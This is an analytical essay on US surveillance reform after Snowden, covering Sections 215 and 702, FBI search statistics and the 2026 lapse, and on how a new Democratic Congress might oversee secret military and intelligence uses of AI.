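On 24 July 2013, seven weeks after the first Snowden story, the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to the defence spending bill that would have ended funding for the bulk collection of phone records. The vote was 217 to 205, so seven switched votes would have reversed the result. Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, had proposed the amendment. 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats supported it, but President Obama and the Republican leadership opposed it. Because both parties were split, voters who wanted to end the programme could not have done so just by choosing a party.

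Obama, who had already won his last election, then acted alone. In January 2014 he issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which let agencies use communications collected in bulk for only six purposes, such as counterterrorism and cybersecurity, but did not limit how much they collected. It also gave foreigners some of the privacy protections that Americans had. The agencies published their rules for following it, but outsiders could not see whether analysts obeyed them. Separately, Obama cut the phone searches from three rounds to two and had the court approve each starting number.

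Meanwhile the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued. People who suspect secret surveillance usually can't prove that it affected them, but the ACLU could, because it was a Verizon customer and Snowden had leaked an order to Verizon. On 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges thought the government had stretched the word "relevant" too far by storing everyone's call records in case some proved useful. They did not rule on whether the programme was constitutional. They also let it continue for the time being, because Section 215 would expire within weeks and Congress was already debating what should follow.

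The expiry date came from a sunset clause, a provision that ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The House passed a replacement, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to renew the old law unchanged, and his side at first blocked the replacement. Section 215 lapsed at the end of May. Two days later the Senate passed the act by 67 votes to 32.

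The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 banned bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies would keep the records, and if the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved, the NSA could get the records of a specific number's contacts and of those contacts' contacts. Congress also told the court to hear from outside lawyers in some important cases, and required agencies to publish yearly statistics. The NSA switched off the bulk programme that November.

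Congress had faced the same deadline in 2010 and 2011, before the government had confirmed the bulk programme, and both times it renewed Section 215 without restricting it. In July 2013 the public knew about the programme, but there was no deadline and the House voted to let it continue. In 2015 members faced both publicity and a deadline. Three episodes are weak evidence, and by 2015 Obama also wanted to end the programme. But the leak seems to have made many members willing to act, and the deadline made it harder for the others to stall.

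Electoral turnover explains much less of the change. In November 2014, a Senate with a Democratic majority fell two votes short of the 60 needed to take up a somewhat stricter version of the act. Republicans had just won control of the next Senate, which passed the act seven months later over its majority leader's objections.

### A replacement that the NSA gave up

The new phone records programme was legally narrower but still collected a great deal. In 2017 the NSA had 40 targets under it and received 534 million call records, many of them duplicates. In June 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the programme since 2015, because phone companies had sent some data the NSA had no right to hold. It stopped using the programme in early 2019.

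The programme had also produced very little. In February 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported that the programme had cost $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The FBI looked into one of these leads and took no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation.

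The NSA ended this programme without an order from any president, which counts against Glennon's view that security programmes are easier to grow than to shrink. But the programme was expensive and barely worked, and the Trump administration still asked Congress to make the legal power for it permanent in case the NSA wanted it again.

Congress let that power lapse instead. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020, four days after the House had voted 278 to 136 to renew it with changes. The Senate passed its own version in May by 80 votes to 16. Trump then threatened a veto because he was angry about mistakes the Justice Department's inspector general had found in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former adviser to his campaign. House leaders withdrew the bill, and Congress never revived it.

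The lapse of Section 215 removed less authority than the votes suggest. Agencies could still use it in investigations begun before the deadline. For new investigations, they fell back on an older law that covers a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car hire firms. ODNI still reports on business records orders each year, and the number of phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers in the records rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025.

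### Pressure from Europe

European judges don't answer to American voters, but they could block data transfers that mattered to Washington. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad only if it will have roughly the same protection there. After Snowden's disclosures, an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the US, where the NSA could get it. The EU's highest court agreed with him in 2015 and struck down the agreement that let companies make such transfers. In July 2020 it struck down the replacement because US agencies could collect more than was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court.

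Thousands of companies had relied on the second agreement. In October 2022 Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which told agencies to collect communications only to the extent necessary for a listed objective and proportionate to it. People in approved countries could now complain to an official in ODNI and then to a new review court inside the Justice Department. The court's decisions bind the agencies. The European Commission approved a third agreement in July 2023.

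It is hard to tell whether the agencies now collect less than they would have without the order. People who complain learn only that the review found no violation or that the government has dealt with one, not whether any agency spied on them. According to ODNI, PCLOB found in September 2025 that the agencies had successfully updated their policies, but that does not show what analysts did. The number of Section 702 targets grew by 42% between 2022 and 2025, though it might have grown faster without the order.

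Trump could revoke the order on his own, as he did with NSM-25, but that would endanger the data agreement, which American companies need. In April 2026 ODNI still listed the order among the agencies' duties. The companies' interest in the agreement may be protecting the order better than any group of American voters could.

### What happened to searches for Americans' messages

Section 702 has changed more often because of compliance failures than because of votes in Congress. For years the NSA scanned internet traffic for messages that mentioned a target's email address, even if neither the sender nor the recipient was a target. In 2016 the agency admitted to the surveillance court that analysts had repeatedly broken the rules by searching this material for information about Americans. The court delayed its yearly approval, and in April 2017 the NSA ended this "about" collection. In 2024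 Congress removed the option of restarting it.

Congress renewed Section 702 for six years in January 2018, after the House rejected a broad warrant requirement by 233 votes to 183. The renewal still required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2023, the FBI had never applied for one, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB).

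The surveillance court had more influence. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's search practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began to require written reasons for searches, but in 2020 and 2021 agents still ran improper searches on people arrested during protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then changed its software, required prior approval for some searches and introduced penalties for careless ones.

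The number of searches fell sharply. The first two figures below are from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, and the last three are from ODNI's report.

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans' data | Changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One cyber investigation accounted for about 1.9 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Agents had to choose to include Section 702 data, instead of searching it by default |
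| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless searches from June; one search system lost access in September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New act in April required approval of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new act |

All five figures count each search term once, no matter how often agents used it. The FBI used to count every search, which produced totals of up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article from the Brennan Center, compares the 200,000 with the 57,094 for 2023 and notes that the counting had changed. The fall was about 52% when both years are counted the same way, rather than the 72% that comparison implies.

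The FBI counts searches rather than people, so searches for one American's name, passport number and several email addresses each count separately. If agents run 50 searches as a batch and only one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

Ninety-eight percent of the fall in FBI searches since 2021 came before the 2024 counting year began, although supporters of Section 702 credit the April 2024 act for the low numbers. The new penalties and the system change in 2023 may also explain part of the drop in 2024. Several FBI employees told the inspector general that some agents now avoided searches because they feared discipline or were tired of audits. Some witnesses worried that the FBI might miss a threat as a result. Fewer searches can therefore mean fewer abuses, less useful work, or both.

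The counts for 2024 and 2025 are also too low. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI agents were using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let agents open a chosen person's messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so nobody counted or audited these searches, and agents probably did not get the approvals the act required. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025. Just Security concludes that the true totals for both years are unknown.

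The government's fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports that 98.9% of the FBI searches reviewed followed the rules. But that rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans, so it doesn't measure how well the filter identifies such searches. The number of search terms for Americans that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center approved or used rose from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025.

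AI could widen such gaps. FISA defines a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve messages. An agent who asks a language model what a foreign target's contacts have been discussing may never type an American's name, but the answer could still describe an American's emails. Government lawyers might decide that this is a query, as they eventually did with the filter. Until then, the official count could fall while agents learned more about Americans.

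### The tied vote of 2024

Congress came closest to requiring a warrant for these searches on 12 April 2024, when an amendment failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats supported it. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican who had favoured a warrant rule before he became Speaker, opposed it. Brookings notes that the Biden administration also opposed it.

A different result in one 2022 House race could have changed the outcome of that vote, but probably not the law. The Senate rejected a narrower warrant amendment a week later by 50 votes to 42, and Biden might have vetoed a bill that included a warrant requirement. Because both parties were split, a voter who wanted a warrant requirement would have needed to know the local candidate's own view.

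Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years. It required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every FBI search for an American and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

The same act also expanded surveillance by widening the range of companies that must help and adding drug trafficking to the subjects of foreign intelligence. In February 2025, the surveillance court rejected the government's first certification on drugs because the rules protecting Americans were too loose, but it approved a revised version in April. A renewal deadline puts pressure on both sides, and the agencies' supporters also used this one to get changes they wanted.

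### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 act set the next deadline for April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that as the deadline approached, members of both parties held out for a warrant rule, and Congress extended the law by just ten days. In late April, Congress agreed to extend it again, to 12 June.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had used his housing job to accuse several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud. Democrats did not want him in charge of the intelligence agencies and said they would support no extension while he was in line for the post. Trump moved his start date forward to 19 June and told him to begin shrinking the office, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) by ASA, a trade association of subcontractors. Trump also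 said he would oppose an extension unless Congress tied it to an election bill.

On 11 June the House rejected another extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198. In the Senate, nearly all Democrats and some Republicans had turned down a three-year renewal, according to California Insider. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that the White House nominated a permanent director to settle the quarrel over Pulte. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, praised the nominee, but the House had left for recess. Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June. It had lapsed once before, in April 2024, when the Senate missed the deadline by less than an hour.

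Collection continued after Section 702 expired because Congress had written the sunset clause to keep existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court had approved new certifications in March 2026, so companies still have to hand over data. The court's order is secret, but the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027. Section 702 also still protects the companies from lawsuits, and the court can punish any that refuse. The Congressional Research Service points out that in 2008 the court enforced a directive under an earlier surveillance law that had expired, which makes a successful refusal unlikely.

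The real deadline is therefore nine months after the official one. If Congress does nothing by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, which requires showing that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. It had 577 times as many targets under Section 702 in 2025 as under individual orders, so it would have to drop most of them or find another way to reach them. Officials say over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702, according to Michigan Public (2026). Outsiders can't check that figure or tell how much of the information the agencies could get elsewhere.

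A president may also be able to partly undo a sunset clause alone, by issuing an executive order that survives any court challenge. Six days before the lapse, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to identify the intelligence it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

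The November midterms then changed the bargaining. Himes, who was in line to chair his committee in the new Democratic House, wanted to renew Section 702 before the new members arrived. He said that if Congress waited, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the NDAA, the yearly defence policy bill, which members are reluctant to vote down.

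Opponents also thought the election had helped them. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress presents a letter in which 27 groups asked Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, and predicts that supporters of a warrant rule will have more leverage in the new Congress. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

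By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed Section 702 or passed a warrant rule. In mid-November negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the defence bill and had not decided whether to include Section 702 in it. If they leave it out, the new Congress will have about ten weeks between taking office in January and the expected end of collection.

### What caused each change

The table scores the main changes on the four tests. The trigger is the event without which the change probably wouldn't have happened when it did.

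| Change | Main trigger | Effect: did practice differ? | Cause: was it an election? | Verification: can outsiders check? | Durability: is it hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-28, 2014 | Leak | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| End of bulk phone collection, 2015 | Leak, helped by a court and a sunset clause | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| End of "about" collection, 2017 | Compliance failure | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, since 2024 |
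| Court orders for some FBI searches, 2018 | Sunset clause | Hardly | No | Yes | No |
| Closure of the second phone programme, 2019 | Compliance failure and low yield | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes, since 2020 |
| Lapse of Section 215, 2020 | Sunset clause | Partly | Indirectly | Partly | Yes, so far |
| FBI's own search rules, 2019–2023 | Compliance failure, pursued by a court | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
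| Executive Order 14086, 2022 | Foreign pressure | Unclear | Probably not | Partly | Partly |
| Search rules in the 2024 act | Sunset clause | Partly | No | Partly | No, they depend on Section 702 |
| Lapse of Section 702, 2026 | Sunset clause | Not yet | Indirectly | Partly | Unsettled |

No election was the main trigger of any of these changes. Elections may still have influenced them if members of Congress acted on what they thought voters would punish. The table includes only attempts to restrain surveillance, so it would not show an election that led to more of it.

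The end of bulk phone collection is the most important success in the table, but its cause is open to dispute. The House Judiciary Committee approved the USA FREEDOM Act by 25 votes to 2 a week before the appeals court ruled, so the bill already had strong committee support when the full House passed it six days after the ruling. The ruling probably mattered more in the Senate, because McConnell could no longer promise that renewing the old text would keep the programme legal. Both the lawsuit and the bill depended on the leak, which is why the leak comes first.

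Biden issued Executive Order 14086, but Trump's officials had begun talks with the European Commission on a new data agreement in August 2020, a month after the court struck down the old one. If Trump had won in 2020, his administration would probably have made some kind of concession too, though perhaps a weaker one.

People also disagree about why Section 702 lapsed in 2026. EPIC (2026) blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reform, while Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026) emphasises the Democrats' objections to Pulte. The dispute over warrants came first and explains why Congress had managed only short extensions. Congress would probably have passed another extension if Pulte had not been appointed, since Himes and other leading Democrats went back to seeking renewal once Pulte was gone. The 2024 election contributed by allowing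 Trump to appoint Pulte, but few people can have voted with that in mind.

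## What a new majority in Congress can do about secret AI programmes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking at least 258 of the 435 seats in the House (AP, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). Trump stays in office until January 2029, so for two years the security agencies will answer both to a president who wants them to adopt AI faster and to congressional committees led by his opponents.

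### What changes hands in January 2027

| Power | What the new majority can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chairs | Choose the subjects of hearings, direct most of the staff, ask for briefings | Officials can stall, or answer only in closed session |
| Subpoenas | Order officials and companies to testify or hand over documents | The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute anyone who refuses |
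| Confirmations (Senate only) | Reject a nominee, or ask for promises first | The president can leave an acting official in the post |
| Defence and intelligence bills | Write the first draft, including limits on AI | The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, and the president can veto |
| Spending bills | Cut money or attach conditions to it | The same |

A new majority in Congress would not give Democrats control of any agency. No committee can cancel a contract, publish the secret annex to NSPM-11 or order an analyst to stop using a model.

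Subpoenas can take years to enforce when the president tells officials to resist. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House lawyer. After a long court fight, he testified in June 2021, when Trump was out of office. A committee might get further with suppliers such as Palantir and OpenAI, which can't claim executive privilege (a president's right to keep some advice and documents confidential), though the government could still object to their discussing classified work.

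Confirmation hearings may be the better way to influence how agencies use AI. A senator could ask a nominee for director of the NSA to promise the committee a list of the agency's uses of language models. The promise would not be law, but a director who broke it would still have to appear before the same committee. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny*, reports that Senate Democrats will control these hearings and that Representative Bennie Thompson expects House Democrats to investigate how the administration has used the Department of Homeland Security. The department's intelligence office compiled the dossiers on protesters in 2020, so Thompson could extend that inquiry to the office's AI tools.

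### The votes needed to overrule Trump

A bill that Trump vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber override him. When every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 258 seats, House Democrats would need 32 of the 177 Republicans, or about 18%.

The Senate is harder. Democrats need at least 51 seats to control it, because the Republican vice president breaks ties. With exactly 51, they would need 16 of the 49 Republicans, about a third, for a two-thirds vote. Each further Democratic seat would lower that number by one. With 51 seats, they would also need nine Republican votes to end debate and pass most bills.

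Democrats are split on surveillance, but these sums assume that they all vote together. In the tied 2024 House vote on warrants, more Republicans than Democrats supported the stricter rule. A coalition to restrain the agencies could include members of both parties, so the seat totals are a rough guide at best.

Trump vetoed the defence bill, the NDAA, in December 2020, partly because it required the military to rename bases that honoured Confederate officers. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. A limit on AI therefore has a much better chance inside the NDAA than in a bill of its own, because the NDAA also authorises soldiers' pay and few members want to vote against that.

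The last Democratic majority to face a Republican president over a secret programme had less success. Democrats won both chambers in 2006 and passed an intelligence bill that would have limited CIA interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual. George W. Bush vetoed it in March 2008. The House voted 225 to 188 to override him, 51 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The same majority also expanded warrantless surveillance in August 2007, seven months after taking over, because many Democrats feared being blamed for an attack.

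### How members of Congress learn secrets

The law tells the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Fewer than 50 of Congress's 535 members sit on these committees. For covert action, in which the government hides its role, the president must also sign a written finding and report it to the committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can restrict that report to eight members: each party's leader in each chamber and its senior member on each intelligence committee.

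The Pentagon reports mainly to the armed services and appropriations committees. For the most sensitive special access programmes, the defence secretary can limit the briefing to those committees' chairs and senior minority members. Frontier models are due to go into special access programmes, so a handful of legislators may be the only elected officials outside the executive branch who know about some of the most consequential uses.

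Members of Congress don't need a security clearance because they are elected, but their staff do, and the executive branch carries out the checks. The committees employ cleared specialists, but most members outside them have little expert help with the most sensitive material. Even committee members usually attend the most restricted briefings without staff.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance in July 2003. Afterwards he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove that he had objected. A senator in the same position today might have to judge whether a language model summarises intercepted messages reliably, with only the officials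 who want to use it there to answer questions.

Members who learn something alarming have few ways to tell the public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But each chamber can punish its members for revealing secrets, and agencies may tell a committee less if they expect it to leak.

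An intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information about an AI programme. The president then has five days to object, and if he does, the full chamber can decide whether to publish. In 2018 the House committee used this procedure to release a memo criticising the FBI, and Trump did not object. The minority party can't win such a vote on its own, so this is one power over secrecy that depends on the election.

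The intelligence committees write a yearly bill that authorises the agencies' programmes, with the figures in a classified annex that members read in a secure room. The appropriations committees then provide the money, most of it through the defence spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives one headline figure, nearly $1.1 trillion, for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together. The government also publishes two yearly totals for intelligence, which for fiscal 2024 were $76.5 billion for national programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones. Neither total shows how much any agency spent on AI.

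### Why members seldom look

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for legislators to supervise an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine samples of the agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups look at the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, so that Congress steps in only when somebody objects. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, because on patrol they would spend most of their time on work that troubles nobody, while resolving a complaint earns them a voter's gratitude.

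Congress can rely on complaints to oversee a pensions office, because people notice when a payment doesn't arrive. This works badly for secret AI, because the people it harms may never find out or, like an Iranian family, have no member of Congress to call. If the committees hear no complaints, they can't tell whether nothing has gone wrong or nobody was able to complain. Legislators therefore have to inspect the programmes regularly themselves or make the agencies bring problems to light, for example through a duty to report software failures.

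Few members of Congress want to do routine oversight of intelligence agencies, and Amy Zegart explains why in *Eyes on Spies* (2011). Senators on the agriculture committee can tell voters about the money they bring home, but a senator who makes the NSA test a model properly can't tell anyone, and the voters who benefit are spread across many states. Members also arrive knowing little about intelligence and need years to learn it, yet the House limits most members of its intelligence committee to eight years out of any twelve. The Senate had a similar limit until 2004.

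Zegart also blames the division between the committees that authorise programmes and those that fund them, which lets an agency that loses in one committee try the other. The commission on the September 2001 attacks proposed combining the two jobs in one committee. Congress refused, and Zegart concludes that legislators have kept oversight weak because they would lose power or votes by strengthening it.

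Her argument suggests that the new majority will do less about secret AI than its powers allow. But AI is now a prominent issue, and many Democratic voters will reward any investigation of Trump's appointees. These incentives could lead to many hearings about misconduct by individual officials and very few about how the agencies test their models.

### The Senate's inquiry into CIA torture

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of the CIA's interrogation programme shows what a committee can do when it actively looks for problems, but also how late that work can start. The CIA told the committee's chair and vice chair about its harsh methods in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them. In November 2005 a Republican Senate voted down an independent commission on the treatment of prisoners, and the next day CIA officers destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The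 CIA did not tell the committee's other members about the methods until 6 September 2006, the day Bush revealed the programme to the public.

Democrats took over the Senate in January 2007, but the Senate Intelligence Committee began looking closely at the CIA's detainee interrogations only that December, when the *New York Times* reported that the agency had destroyed videotapes of them. Staff first read the cables that described what the tapes had shown, and their findings were bad enough that in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full inquiry. The change of majority helped, because the new chair wanted an investigation that the old majority had resisted, but it took a press report to start one.

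The CIA made the staff work in a building it had leased in Virginia, on computers it had supplied. It paid contractors to read every document before the staff could, which helped push its costs above $40 million. In 2010 about 920 documents disappeared from the staff's system. The White House held back about 9,400 others while it considered claiming executive privilege, and the committee never received them. Republican staff left the inquiry in 2009, after the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation that made CIA officers unwilling to give interviews.

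The worst clash was over an internal CIA review that supported some of the committee staff's conclusions. The staff had found it on the system, and in January 2014 CIA employees searched the staff's side of the network to find out how they had got it. The agency's inspector general concluded that the search was improper, and its director, John Brennan, apologised.

All of this happened under Barack Obama, a Democrat who had banned the methods in his first week. The committee's chair was also a Democrat and agreed with him about torture, yet the inquiry lasted more than five years. A president of either party has reasons to protect an agency's secrets, because he needs its cooperation on other matters.

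The staff reviewed more than six million pages and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. The committee published a roughly 500-page summary in December 2014. It found that the CIA's interrogation methods were more brutal than the agency had admitted, that they had not produced the unique intelligence the agency claimed, and that at least 26 of the 119 prisoners had not met the CIA's own standard for detention. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed the finding about intelligence. They fairly complained that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved, although the staff had used records of earlier interviews.

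In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to confine all agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, and the rule became law in that year's NDAA. Bush had vetoed much the same limit in 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress. It passed under Republican majorities in 2015 because the committee had published its evidence and the president was willing to sign. Like Obama's 2009 order, the law mainly makes it harder for the CIA to restart its interrogation programme.

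Electoral turnover also damaged the inquiry. The committee released its summary less than four weeks before Republicans took over the Senate. The new chairman, Richard Burr, then asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report, which is still secret.

An inquiry into a secret AI programme might lack the kind of records that the torture inquiry relied on. Staff on that inquiry could reconstruct events because CIA officers had described them to one another in cables and emails. If a model does the work, the evidence is instructions, outputs and logs, which the agency may not keep, and the supplier may have replaced the model before an inquiry begins. However, a language model could search six million pages in days, if the agency let the committee use one on site.

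### The double black box

Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for an opaque AI system used behind government secrecy. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security summary of her book of the same name, she argues that the AI's opacity makes every existing difficulty of oversight worse.

A missile strike in the war with Iran illustrates her point. It hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude on the first day of the war and that some people suspected it had played a part in the strike. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on Maven and the officials behind it. In his account, old data still showed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, though it was no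 longer part of the compound by 2016.

A committee investigating a strike has to decide whether it was lawful, and secrecy already makes that hard. If AI was used in the strike, members with the whole file may still not know whether the software could tell a school from a barracks well enough to satisfy the law of war. They also have to judge whether the commander decided sensibly, which now depends on how good the system's recommendation was and whether the commander could have known how good it was.

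Blame also becomes harder to assign, because it could fall on the officer who approved the target, the staff who left the database out of date, the company that built the software or the official who bought it. Officials who once kept the reasons for their decisions secret may now be unable to explain those decisions at all.

The argument that AI models are opaque can be taken too far. Investigators can't see inside an analyst's mind either, and analysts may misremember why they chose a target. A tester can run a thousand slight variations of an image through a model and count its mistakes. If Baker is right about the school, the crucial error was an old database entry, which an investigator could find without understanding any model. A model's opacity matters most when the inputs were correct and the output was still wrong.

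Deeks calls those who check secret programmes on the public's behalf "surrogates". The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She thinks they will need help from foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies, all of which have something the agencies need. An ally that shares intelligence, for example, can ask how an American model will use it. She also sees a role for the public, since complaints about consumer AI may influence what companies build and therefore what agencies can buy. That influence seems slight, because a company can build a separate version for the government.

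Deeks's main proposal to Congress is a law on high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the covert action statute. A senior official might have to approve a risky use in writing, and the agency would have to tell the committees. If Congress can't agree on such a law, she wants it at least to require reports on the agencies' AI, as it already does for offensive cyber operations. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Within the executive branch, she wants lawyers to be involved before an agency adopts a tool, and several departments to review the riskiest tools together.

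The covert action statute is a partly useful model for a law on AI. It requires the president to approve each operation in writing, which makes it easier to assign blame, but it also lets the president brief only eight members of Congress. Restricted briefings of this kind left Senator Jay Rockefeller without anyone to consult. A law on AI would work better if it guaranteed that cleared technical staff could attend briefings.

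Most of Deeks's proposals need Trump's signature or cooperation, but the joint committee doesn't, because the House and Senate can create one by a resolution that doesn't go to the president. Democrats also don't need his permission to hire people who understand machine learning for existing committees, although the executive branch would still have to give them security clearances. These changes would be small, but they would address the lack of expertise that Zegart describes, and the majority could start on them in January.

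### Duties already in law

The new chairs will also inherit reporting requirements that a Republican Congress imposed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. Many encourage the adoption of AI, and a few give Congress ways to find out what the Pentagon is doing with it.

One of these provisions required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for advanced AI, including safeguards that keep people in charge of decisions. By the end of June, no public document showed that the Pentagon had created it, though the law does not require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, about four weeks after the new members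 arrive, which gives the chairs an easy early test of whether the department takes them seriously.

Another provision requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and an assessment of every major system by January 2028. Several generations of models will have been replaced by then. The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems still in research. This definition covers Maven and GenAI.mil but could miss a far more capable model that 50 people use inside a special access programme. Basumallik and colleagues rightly suggest that Congress ask about such systems.

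The 2026 act also requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives the review of an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and state the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length, although details can go in a classified annex. Congress has created one of McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms for itself, but it relies on the Pentagon to report its own waivers.

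Congress can punish a department that ignores such duties. In the same act, it withheld a quarter of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds more such travel restrictions in the Senate's next defence bill. These restrictions cost the country nothing and directly affect the official responsible, but a secretary who is willing to give up travel can refuse to comply for a long time.

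### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The bill for the following year goes much further on AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 in June 2026, and the House passed a different one in July. The table compares the Senate committee's text with the House committee's.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Puts "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, with detailed requirements | Gives the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, which must identify the commanders responsible |
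| Failures | A repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme to track, analyse and fix AI incidents and weaknesses |
| Faster adoption | A system for using AI agents across the department "at scale and speed" | A framework for approving and deploying new models quickly |

The Senate text is the stricter of the two. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee spelled out what Directive 3000.09 had left vague about human judgment. People must be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them enough information to do so and keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets.

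In a case like the Iranian school, those records would let an investigator check whether the system used an old database entry. They would be less useful for a language model, because a model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. A log of the model's inputs and recommendations would still be far better evidence than an officer's memory.

The text would also make the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. The department's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That office faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the text does not mention the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review in an emergency.

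The committee would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would turn the principle Congress stated in 2024 into a clear ban. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

The weakest part concerns surveillance inside the United States. The Arms Control Association judges the committee's language less specific than that in other Democratic senators' bills. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomes a requirement for privacy impact assessments, but these only make officials record the risk to privacy and need not stop them from taking it. The AI provisions also cover only the Defense Department, so they would not bind the CIA or the FBI. Even on warfare, Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection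 in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

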